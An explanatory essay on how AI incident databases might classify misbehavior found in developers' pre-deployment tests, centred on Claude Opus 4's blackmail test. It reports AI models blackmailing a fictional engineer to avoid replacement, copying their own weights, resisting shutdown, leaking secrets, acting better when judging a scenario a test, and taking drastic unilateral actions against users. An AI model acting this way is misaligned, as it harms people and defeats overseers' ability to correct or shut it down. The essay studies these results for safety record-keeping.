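# Recording misbehavior from developers' pre-deployment tests in AI incident databases

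## Disclosed test behavior and the databases that might record it

AI incident databases are public collections of cases in which AI systems have harmed people, property or institutions. Their founders took the idea from aviation, where investigators archive crashes and near misses so that other airlines can avoid them. AI developers separately publish accounts of how new models behaved, and misbehaved, in tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the model, cast as an office assistant, often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to stop the engineer from replacing it. Anthropic invented the office, the engineer and the affair for the test. If a newspaper covers the story and a reader submits the article to an incident database, an editor has to decide what to file.

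### What developers test and publish

Developers use pre-deployment testing to find out what a model does before customers can use it. They give the model questions, tasks and simulated workplaces, score its responses, and use the results to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. They publish the model with a system card, a report that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

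Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 (versions saved at different points in training), including some without safety training. One internal team measured dangerous capabilities and another criticized its findings. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the company's scaling policy then set the level of protection. They chose a stricter level than for the company's previous model because they could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The blackmail result had little visible influence on that choice. It comes from another part of the card, an "alignment assessment", included for the first time, in which Anthropic looked for deception, hidden goals and similar faults.

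A card consists mostly of rates. Claude Opus 4 gave a harmless answer to 98.43 percent of plainly harmful requests over tens of thousands of prompts, which leaves hundreds of failures. Filing each failure as an incident would be absurd. The blackmail result is also a rate. It is a share of runs, where a run is one complete attempt by a model at a test scenario, but it reads like an event because it has characters and a plot.

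Cards are also more likely to change after publication than news articles or court filings. Anthropic revised the Claude Opus 4 card twice in the months after publication, the second time to correct its scores on a coding test, so an archived copy may differ from the current one. A developer may also publish a card without releasing the model to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided to give only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

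Outsiders can check only part of what a system card contains. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared several developers' cards. They found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal test frameworks, very large amounts of computing power or settings that Anthropic does not offer the public. They found similar practices across the industry. They were criticizing benchmark scores, but a database editor would have the same difficulty checking a behavioral test if the developer did not release the full prompts and transcripts.

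Outside evaluators provide some of the missing check, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI works with them. Some run their own tests on early versions of a model, some review the company's methods, and some are subject experts who try the model on tasks from their field. Where a test requires it, OpenAI gives evaluators versions with fewer safeguards or lets them read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal scheming that is not apparent in the final answer. The evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay all of them, regardless of the result. Its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, but not research results from a version already on general release.

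These terms affect which findings reach a database. Findings from outside tests before release generally become public with the developer's consent, either in the evaluator's own report or as a summary in the system card. After release, an evaluator can test the public version much as any customer can, with fewer restrictions. An editor who reads only system cards therefore sees only what the developer chose to include.

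### Elicited and unprompted behavior

The reports describe two kinds of misbehavior that are easily confused in a short news item. Elicited behavior is misbehavior that a test was designed to draw out. For example, Anthropic built the blackmail scenario so that the model could only threaten the engineer or accept its replacement, and noted that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing against its replacement. Unprompted behavior is misbehavior that arises during a task or test with another purpose, such as when a model cheats on a test of its programming ability.

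A single system card can report both constructed scenarios and observed conduct. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic constructed scenarios and also reviewed the model's conduct during training and in pilot use inside and outside the company. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A scenario that leaves a model no ethical option can show that it is capable of blackmail, but gives a poor estimate of how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office. Anthropic wrote that its extreme cases did not appear to reflect a tendency present in ordinary contexts. Cheating on a programming exercise is better evidence of everyday conduct, though it too may happen entirely inside a closed test environment and hurt nobody.

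Some cases fall in between. Anthropic's testers put Claude Opus 4 in a situation where its users were doing something gravely wrong, gave it a command line and told it to "take initiative". It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking the users out of systems or writing to the press and the police. The wrongdoing was staged, but a real customer might well write that instruction, and Anthropic advised customers to be careful with it.

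### How four collections take in material

The databases sort their material with a handful of terms:

- An **incident** is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm to people, property or the environment.
- **Near harm** is a chain of events that could readily have caused harm but that something outside the system stopped, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot.
- An **issue** is the AI Incident Database's category for a hazard or concern without a qualifying event.
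- A **hazard**, in the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, while the OECD reserves that word for actual harm, so the robot case in the example would be an incident in one collection and presumably a hazard in the other. In aviation, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Defining an “AI Incident”*, an "incident" is a case where the risk of an accident rises substantially, and "accident" is the word for serious damage or death.

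Anyone may submit a report to the **AI Incident Database** (AIID), and human editors review each one. Sean McGregor, who began the work in 2018, gave its size as 6,173 reports in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US standards agency NIST. The database's unit is the incident ID, a numbered record in which an editor summarizes one event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, distinguish this from a report, which is a source document such as a news article. Ten newspaper articles about the blackmail test would make ten reports and at most one incident.

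Anyone who enters a report must mark it as "Incident" or "Issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed indexing issues separately because, two years after the database opened, its review queue had filled with submissions that were informative about risk but did not qualify as incidents. A developer's own disclosure is acceptable, but it must describe an event. Atherton and McGregor put company disclosures in the highest class of source for a new record, alongside court filings and regulators' notices.

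What a database records also depends on where its editors look. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Daniel Atherton reported 148 new incident IDs for May to July 2026, including a large group from Kosovo, which Atherton attributed partly to having deliberately gone back through the Kosovo press. A systematic reading of system cards could produce a similar cluster. Companies seldom supply missing incident records themselves. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor explains that a written record of harm may reach a plaintiff's lawyer.

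The **OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor** (AIM) collects and classifies news reports automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the majority label determines how the event is classified. If the event summary suggests an incident but two of three articles read like hazards, the monitor records a hazard. Of roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day, between 10 and 30 remain; the OECD gives both figures.

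This monitor can include press coverage of a system card but not the card itself, at least until the OECD finishes the open submission process it is developing. The label therefore depends on the journalists' wording. Articles that lead with the threat and mention the fictional engineer much later might well receive a different label from articles that begin with the test. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events. Test results that journalists rediscover months afterwards could therefore be recorded as new events.

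The **MIT AI Incident Tracker** takes all its reports from the AIID and classifies them with a language model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes this pipeline, which has now classified about 1,600 incidents. The model rates the severity of ten types of harm and assigns each incident a risk domain and subdomain, a tier under the European Union's AI Act, and a cause, which includes the stage of the system's life from which the harm stems. The tracker's coverage therefore depends on the AIID's editors. If they accept a laboratory test as an incident, the model will score it for harm, but a test they file as an issue will presumably not appear among the tracker's incidents.

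METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, does not require harm for a case to be included in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It collected cases in which an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, clearly acted against its user's intention. The cases come from METR's own capability tests, from public documents including system cards, and from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it did to hide that. It excludes tests designed to elicit misbehavior, such as the blackmail scenario, but unprompted deception described in a system card could qualify.

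### Three ways to answer

A database editor can record the blackmail story as an issue or hazard, keep it as a research finding, or exclude it. The choice matters most to people who later search the database.

Recording the test as an issue or hazard makes it findable while marking it as something short of harm. A regulator looking for early signs of trouble from AI agents would then find it alongside real cases. The AIID record would be thin, however, because the database attaches its tags for developer, system and harmed party to incident IDs. A report filed only as an issue therefore adds nothing to the incident count on Anthropic's page. The OECD's monitor lists hazards and incidents together, so anyone who adds up the two will count a test involving a fictional engineer along with cases involving real victims. The vendor Enkrypt AI has tried to prevent this in its *Agent Incident Registry*,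 which includes researchers' demonstrations but keeps them out of the category of realized harm.

Tests can instead be kept as research findings, either in the literature or in a separate catalogue with fields suited to experiments. This suits them better than the AIID's incident form, which has fields for a date, a deployer and a harmed party but none for the number of runs, the wording of the prompt or the rate at which the behavior occurred. Readers need those details to judge a test. However, searchers must already know that the other collection exists. Unless the database links to it, someone who searches for "blackmail" will find only cases with victims and may conclude that nobody had anticipated the behavior.

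Excluding test behavior keeps a database to its original purpose and gives the count of its records a fairly definite meaning. But it leaves no record of the decision, so someone who searches and finds nothing cannot tell whether an editor rejected the test, nobody submitted it, or no such test took place.

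## What the databases' written rules say about tests

Until 2022, editors of the AI Incident Database could only accept a submission as an incident or reject it. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explained why these two options were no longer enough. The database then held more than 300 incidents, drawn from over 2,000 reports, and had a backlog of submissions that warned of a danger without describing an event.

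In a blog post with the same title, McGregor and colleagues gave three headlines that did not qualify. The first, about a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that pressed charges with 97 percent accuracy, did not qualify because the harm they expected had not happened yet. The second warned about deepfakes in online relationships but named no specific case. The third reported that slight changes to street signs could completely fool machine-learning algorithms, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The street-sign story comes closest to a developer's test because somebody had shown that a system could go wrong, and no driver had been harmed.

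The paper describes a harder case, in which the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors were holding the reports until someone could point to a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They could instead have treated the system's existence as an infringement of privacy and equal treatment. But an incident must be a harm that would not have occurred without the AI system, and the human guards might have imposed much the same harm.

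McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a second category, the issue, which covers alleged harms from AI that have "yet to occur or be detected". They borrowed the idea from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, a public catalogue of software flaws, separates a weakness in web-server software from the event in which a server leaks private data. Administrators can repair the weakness without waiting for a leak. The new category would also be useful if governments begin to penalize companies for failing to disclose incidents, because a company could report a problem as an issue and dispute later whether it was an incident.

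The resulting category is broad enough to include both a surveillance system that scans real people every day and a doctored stop sign that hasn't fooled anyone on a road. The label means only that editors found no qualifying event, so readers can't tell from it how close anyone came to harm.

### Five questions for a blackmail threat

Version 2 of the database's editorial guide, which Atherton and McGregor issued on October 1, 2026, expands the short definition of an incident into five questions. Suppose an editor applies them to a single run in which Claude Opus 4 threatens the fictional engineer.

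1. *Is there a specific event?* Editors need a discrete occurrence or a traceable series of occurrences, as opposed to a trend or a general risk. The model did write a threat, at a particular time, on Anthropic's computers. The system card, however, gives the result as a share of runs, and the guide's presumptive exclusions include aggregate claims that editors cannot resolve into identifiable events, unless the claims themselves describe a bounded episode. An editor could reasonably treat the whole series of tests as one bounded episode. The threat passes, though not comfortably.

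2. *Is an AI system identifiable?* This is the easiest question. An editor may accept a case in which the exact model is unknown, provided the source establishes that AI was involved. Here the developer names the model.

3. *Is the AI system causally implicated?* The practical test is whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system. Nobody but the model wrote the threat. The testers did arrange the story so that a threat was one of very few moves open to it, but a system need not be the sole or even the main cause. The threat passes, except that the question presupposes a harm to trace back to the system.

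4. *Is there harm or credible near harm?* An editor must be able to name an affected person, property interest, institution or social system, and a consequence worse than ordinary inconvenience. The engineer has no marriage, reputation or job to lose. There is no actual harm, so the case depends on whether the run was near harm.

5. *Is the evidence adequate?* At least one source must support the essential facts. A company's own disclosure will do. Atherton and McGregor warn that such documents can be self-protective about responsibility, but this matters less when a company volunteers an embarrassing result.

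Harm is the only requirement that the threat clearly fails to meet. Anthropic itself could be considered a victim, because the guide counts reputational injury as harm and headlines about blackmail may have damaged the company's reputation. But that damage would have come from Anthropic's own choice to publish. If it counted, any system card candid enough to damage its developer's reputation would be an incident.

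The database also records allegations without judging whether they are true. In 2022 McGregor and colleagues wrote that most decisions depend on whether somebody is alleging that the stricter criteria have been met. A disputed injury can therefore enter the database on the basis of a complaint. But nobody alleges an injury to this engineer, whom the developer describes as fictional.

Atherton and McGregor also list material that editors should presume does not qualify as an incident, and two entries concern tests. One covers benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that "remain inside testing or private drafting" and have no consequential use. A blackmail threat is not exactly an error, since it fits the model's role in the story, but it did remain inside testing. The other entry covers proof-of-concept security demonstrations, in which researchers show that an attack works, unless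 exploitation has caused harm or there was credible near harm outside the demonstration.

The guide describes these exclusions as presumptions, so a source of an excluded kind may still qualify if it documents a concrete event that meets the causal and harm criteria. This exception would matter if a test had effects outside its setting. If the model had been using a live email account, and its threat had reached a real employee who took it seriously, the test could still have become an incident. But the exception still requires harm, so the original case does not qualify under it.

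Atherton and McGregor call all their rules defaults. An editor may depart from one if following it to the letter would make a record less accurate, harder to read or unfair to the evidence, and should note any departure that affects the boundary of a record. Filing the blackmail run as an incident probably would not make the database more accurate, because the editor would have to name a harmed or nearly harmed party and a deployer, whom the guide defines as whoever operated the system "in the real-world setting".

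### Is a sandbox an outside barrier?

The best remaining argument for calling the run an incident is that it was near harm. Under the guide's rule, something independent of the system must have stopped the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed normally does not count, so an event in which a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify.

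Testers often run AI agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that cuts a model off from real people and systems. The argument is that if a bank employee's intervention makes a case count as near harm, a sandbox should too. The model produced a threat, and only the sandbox, which engineers had set up beforehand, kept it from reaching anyone.

Even if Anthropic had run the same scenario on a machine with an open internet connection, the threat would have harmed no one, because the engineer and the affair were both invented. No barrier prevented harm in that test, whereas the bank employee protected a real customer from a real loss. The guide's rule for attempted attacks makes the same distinction. An attempt can count as near harm if "a real target" entered a chain in which harm was credible, but editors should not count every blocked probe or proof of concept.

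Another reply relies on the definition of an AI system. Atherton and McGregor define it as the whole technical or social arrangement in which AI plays a meaningful part, including interfaces, databases, human operators and workflows. In a test, that arrangement plausibly includes the sandbox, which would then be a built-in safeguard that worked as designed, like the robot's automatic shutdown. This reply is weaker because it depends on where an editor draws the boundary of the system. If human operators are part of the system, a worker who cuts the power to a dangerous robot might be too, yet the guide uses that worker as its example of an *external* intervention.

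So the sandbox argument fails for the fictional engineer. It would be much stronger if testers gave a model working passwords, the model tried to break into a real company, and a network filter blocked the request. Without the filter, somebody would have been harmed. Careful editors could read the guide correctly and still disagree about whether this case counts. The general rule excludes cases where a planned safeguard works, as the filter did. But the rule for attempted attacks accepts those stopped by "an external intervention, failed step, or independent circumstance", and a blocked request could be described as a failed step.

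The general rule also means that the same model behavior may produce several near-harm records for a careless developer and none for one with excellent containment. This is defensible in a database meant to help people learn from accidents, since the careless developer's experience is what others need to hear about. But it makes near-harm records a poor guide to how often models attempt something harmful.

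### If it is not an incident

When editors find no qualifying event, the guide lets them either classify the material as an issue or leave it outside the database's scope. Several of the guide's examples resemble the blackmail result and suggest that it is an issue. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue, and a deceptive image generated in a laboratory demonstration usually is too. Aggregate studies are also issues when they report a pattern without identifying individual cases, and most system cards fit that description.

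Other examples are less clear. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is "usually an issue or product error", and a false legal citation that a lawyer catches in a private draft is treated similarly. Apparently a demonstrated weakness that could affect other users deserves an entry, but a one-off slip may not. The blackmail result looks more like a demonstrated weakness, so it is better classified as an issue. An editor has to infer this by analogy, though, because none of these examples is a behavioral test of a language model.

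The word "alleged" makes it harder to classify the result as an issue. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected, so someone must claim that harm may follow. Anthropic published the result but said that its extreme cases did not seem to reflect the model's ordinary tendencies. Under a strict reading, a journalist or whoever submits the report would therefore have to make the claim of future harm. In practice, an editor would probably not insist on this, since the category is meant for warnings.

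### The OECD's "could plausibly lead to"

The OECD drew its line in a different place. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, built on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments, and started from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

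- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of a hazard is almost identical to that of an incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses are hazards under this scheme. Both categories have serious versions for outcomes such as death, and a serious hazard can also be one that threatens to overwhelm a whole community's ability to cope.

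The blackmail test fits the hazard definition on several points where it failed the AI Incident Database's criteria. The definition covers the *development* of a system as well as its use, and Perset and Aranda add that hazards may be present at any stage of a system's life. It covers a *circumstance* as well as an event, so nobody has to decide whether a rate in a system card counts as an event. It also doesn't require anyone to have been harmed yet. If an office agent threatened to expose a real employee, that person could suffer psychological harm, which falls under health, or damage to reputation, which the OECD places under fundamental rights.

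The most important difference is whether the harm nearly resulted from the recorded events or might result from a later one. The AI Incident Database uses "near harm" for a particular chain of events that nearly hurt someone, while the OECD's "hazard" covers harm that some later event might cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also focuses on the recorded events, defining incidents as events that did or could have caused harm. The blackmail run could not have hurt its fictional target, so on a natural reading it falls outside that definition. It fits the OECD's wording because a later run of the same model in a real office could hurt someone.

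The hazard definition requires that harm be plausible but sets no probability, even though Perset and Aranda describe risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. They say they wanted to avoid being overly prescriptive and to let each jurisdiction decide which hazards to address. They rule out the broadest reading by noting that hazards are not simply AI models in general but also elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The release of a capable model would therefore not be enough, but a finding that a model tends to do a particular thing in particular circumstances might be.

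One way to judge plausibility is to consider how often the test's conditions would occur together in ordinary use. Some are common, since companies let AI agents read email and mailboxes contain secrets. An agent would less often learn both that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible is hiding an affair, and having no other way of objecting would be rarer still. The agent must also be able to send a message without anyone's approval, which depends on how the customer has set it up. An editor would accept the hazard label if it were enough that all these conditions could occur somewhere, but reject it if they all had to be normal features of office life.

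The scale of use supports the second editor's view. The definition requires only that the circumstance could lead to one incident. If a model made one harmful threat per million uses (an invented figure), and each use were independent, the chance of at least one threat in *n* uses would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 63 percent after a million uses and nearly 100 percent after ten million. A behavior can therefore be extremely unlikely in any given office and still be very likely to happen to someone. Nobody can do this calculation properly for blackmail, because the rate in a scenario built to provoke it cannot be used as the rate in ordinary use. But the example shows that "could plausibly lead to" is a low bar for a widely used model.

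A bar this low is a problem because the Chinese prosecutor, the warning about deepfakes, and many announcements of new surveillance products would probably clear it too. A sensible middle course is to require that someone has demonstrated the behavior and that its conditions could foreseeably recur in use, even if rarely. The blackmail test would meet this standard, but a general warning would not, nor would a failure that appears only when researchers have altered a model in ways no customer could. This standard is stricter than the OECD's text, which does not require a demonstration.

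In the OECD's own monitor, language models make these judgments, labeling each news article an incident, a hazard or unrelated. There is no label for research findings, so an article about a blackmail test is either labeled a hazard or left out of the monitor, unless the model mistakes the test for actual harm and labels it an incident. The monitor's published methodology gives the definitions but doesn't say how likely a harm must be, so in practice the threshold depends on how OpenAI's GPT-4o applies the word "plausibly" to each article. The OECD has used this method since November 2024 and is relabeling older entries with it. Until it finishes, a rise in hazards across that date could partly reflect the change of method.

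### Schemes built for coding, defense and testing

Three other schemes treat tests more explicitly, because each has a purpose besides recording events.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote its scheme for researchers who code harms in existing records. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four things for an AI harm: an entity that experiences it, a harm event or a harm issue, a direct link to the system's behavior, and an AI system. Harm definitely occurred in a harm event, while in a harm issue it did not occur but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

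They illustrate the levels with a self-driving car that runs a red light because the sun confuses its sensors. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, that is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, that is an issue, because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later. A near miss depends on "randomness, luck, or atypical intervention", and a sandbox that engineers set up in advance is none of these.

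Hoffmann and Frase also directly address how to classify problems found in tests, which an editor of the AI Incident Database has to work out by analogy. They say that problems developers identify during development, training or testing, before the risk materializes, can be harm issues. Their example is "snow-blindness", the tendency of autonomous cars to lose track of lanes and obstacles in bad weather. Under this rule, the blackmail result looks like a harm issue.

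The requirement of an entity makes this less certain. CSET's researchers adapted the framework to code records in the AI Incident Database, and they decided that tangible harm must affect a specific and potentially identifiable entity. According to the database's list of CSET fields, coders need not know who the entity is, but the information must exist and be discoverable in principle. No investigation could identify the fictional engineer. But Hoffmann and Frase call the snow-blind car a harm issue, even though it has no identifiable victim either. The two passages are consistent only if, for a fault found in testing, the entity can be a kind of person at risk, such as road users in winter or employees whose email an agent can read.

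Blackmail also fits awkwardly because most of its damage is intangible, such as fear, shame and loss of reputation. In the version for the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann and Frase dropped the distinction between intangible harms that had occurred and those that might occur, because the line was unclear and the reports often lacked the necessary detail. Coders who treated a blackmail threat as detrimental content, one of the intangible categories they track, could give the same answer for a threat in a test and a threat to a real person. They would need other fields to tell the two apart, including those that record whether developers were testing the system in controlled conditions and whether it had been deployed or sold.

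In 2023 Hoffmann and Frase thought the database probably underrepresented pre-deployment incidents, because developers rarely published information about how they built their systems. Developers have since published far more of that information in system cards, so a coding rule could now affect many cases rather than a few.

ATLAS, a knowledge base that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains for security teams, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says that ATLAS's case studies come from "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises". Red teaming means attacking a system for its owner's benefit, to find its weaknesses. In ShadowRay, one of the real attacks, unknown intruders exploited a missing authorization check in the AI software Ray for seven months. They stole sensitive information and used other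 people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion.

It makes sense for a collection of attack methods to include exercises alongside a theft on this scale, because defenders want to know whether a technique works, and a realistic exercise can show that without a victim. MITRE has a separate initiative, AI Incident Sharing, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymized data about real incidents in operational systems, so a developer's sandbox test would not belong there.

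*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies, a monthly release schedule and a filter that helps users separate emerging techniques from mature ones. Such a filter is one way to keep demonstrations from crowding out real attacks without excluding the demonstrations. The blackmail test would still be a poor fit for ATLAS, which catalogues adversaries' methods, because Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in response to a story and nobody attacked it. A test in which researchers hid malicious instructions in a document and induced an agent to leak files would fit easily.

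The scheme most hospitable to test results is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. Its basic record is a report, which here means one concrete occurrence of a failure in a general-purpose AI system, with supporting evidence. (In the AI Incident Database, a report is a source document.) AVID's *Database* page sorts reports into four types by the amount of quantitative evidence:

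| Type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful |
| Advisory | A qualitative evaluation based on multiple incidents |
| Measurement | A quantitative evaluation with data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical |

None of the types requires harm. Many of the 2026 entries report the results of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, with names such as "Haiku of Love" and "Fortune Cookie Simulator". Others come from garak, an automated scanner that runs batches of hostile prompts against a model. More than 50 consecutive reports, all dated February 20, 2026, record how one model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed on garak's probes.

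The blackmail result would clearly fit in AVID as a measurement, because it is a rate with a defined metric. It would be a detection if someone set a threshold and the model crossed it. The AVID format also preserves information that an incident record tends to lose. In an older example in AVID's documentation, two reports measure gender bias in the same language model in two contexts, with different metrics and datasets, and both belong to one vulnerability record. Reports on several versions of the blackmail scenario could be grouped in the same way.

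In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports, including results from garak and the evaluation tool Inspect AI, but no new vulnerability records for now, because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. AVID can therefore record that a model failed a test without deciding whether the failure is a lasting weakness. This matters little to a researcher who wants the failure rate and the test method, but regulators still have to work out from the evidence whether anyone is in danger.

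The word "issue" also means different things in these collections, which matters when combining them. In AVID it means a finding from a handful of samples, in the AI Incident Database a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and in CSET's scheme a reasonable probability of harm, including cases where someone escaped harm by luck. A well-measured blackmail rate could be an issue in the AI Incident Database and in CSET's scheme, but AVID would classify it as a different type because it was well measured.

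## Controlled experiments behind the disclosures

Several of those classifications depend on details of the blackmail test, such as whether its conditions could recur in an ordinary office and what else the model could have done. Anthropic's system card covers the test in three paragraphs, which give the design and one rate but not the number of runs or a transcript.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and planted two facts in the emails it could read: the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and the engineer responsible for the switch was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task starts, Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

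In one version of the test, the emails described the new system as more capable than Claude Opus 4 and as sharing its values. Claude Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced, and it chose blackmail in 84 percent of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but the system card doesn't give that figure.

In the version of the test with the 84 percent result, the model was only trying to stop an upgrade, so its resistance can't be defended as protecting its principles. Someone might offer that defense for a model that resisted a successor with worse values.

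When Claude Opus 4 had more options, it preferred to make ethical arguments, such as by emailing pleas to the people who would make the decision. Earlier models shared this preference. When such pleas were impossible in the test scenario, the earlier models also resorted to blackmail in a noticeable fraction of runs, though less often than Claude Opus 4.

In one of the stranger tests in the same assessment, Anthropic let the model find evidence that its makers were about to hand the work over to a version built for a Russian mercenary group. The model then copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to what appeared to be an outside server. Anthropic described this evidence as "stretching the limits of plausibility".

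The card also includes a warning from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired to look for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that an early snapshot of the model schemed so often when deception was useful that it advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of the result to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful system prompts, a fault it believed it had largely corrected before release. A database record that attached Apollo's warning to the released model would identify the wrong version.

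### The Agentic Misalignment study

Later in 2025, *Agentic misalignment* reported a larger series of tests that Anthropic ran on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The model plays "Alex", an agent that reads all the email of a fictional company and can send messages without anyone's approval. It learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. In a first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a real computer desktop by looking at screenshots and moving a virtual mouse. That was too slow for hundreds of runs on many models, so the main experiments supplied the emails as text.

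The researchers varied two pressures on the model, the threat of replacement and a conflict between its goals and the company's. In one example of this conflict, the system prompt told the model to serve American interests while the company was adopting a more global outlook. A second scenario tested for corporate espionage by giving the model secret defense blueprints and a request for them from a supposed competitor. The table shows the number of runs out of 100 in which each selected model misbehaved.

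| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

The rates vary widely within a column and for a single model. GPT-4.1 went from 80 blackmail attempts to none when the researchers removed the conflicting goal, and Qwen3-235B seldom blackmailed anyone but leaked the blueprints in three-quarters of runs. Recording only that a model "blackmails people" would therefore be misleading. The table also helps explain why two figures circulate for Claude Opus 4. The 96 comes from the version with both pressures, while the system card's 84 percent comes from a scenario closer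 to the second column, where the replacement had the same goals.

In the control runs, where the researchers removed both pressures, no model attempted blackmail, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. This is the study's best evidence because it shows that the pressures caused the behavior. If the models sent threats whenever they came across a secret, some would have done so in the control runs.

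In other variations, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 percent of runs when its assigned goal was individual autonomy, and in 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first. A plain instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent, a large reduction but not enough to make the instruction a reliable safeguard. In another scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Seven of the ten models with reported results did so in more than half of their runs.

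In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it wrote that it was in an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time and in a real deployment 21.4 percent, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the deployment was real (about 59 of 107), compared with 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

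The experiment can't establish that the model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching, because the researchers did not assign the model's beliefs. The model judged whether the scenario was a test and chose its action in the same run, so a third factor, such as a line of reasoning that took the story seriously, could have produced both. Anthropic also cautioned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that determines its output. Still, the result counts against the objection that the model blackmailed Kyle because it knew he was fictional. If that were the whole explanation, blackmail should have been more common in the runs the model called tests.

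### The shutdown tests

In a simpler test, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of questions to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model learned that using the command again would run a script to shut it down. If the model still managed to answer further questions, the researchers counted the run as resistance to shutdown.

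According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which reviews these results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 of every 100 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 runs in 100 for o3 and none for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72.

Critics can explain much of this without supposing that a model wants to survive. The model has a task to finish, and its instructions don't specify whether the task or the shutdown takes priority. If it works around the script, it may just be resolving that ambiguity in favor of the task. The OpenAI results fit this explanation well, since one added instruction nearly eliminated the behavior.

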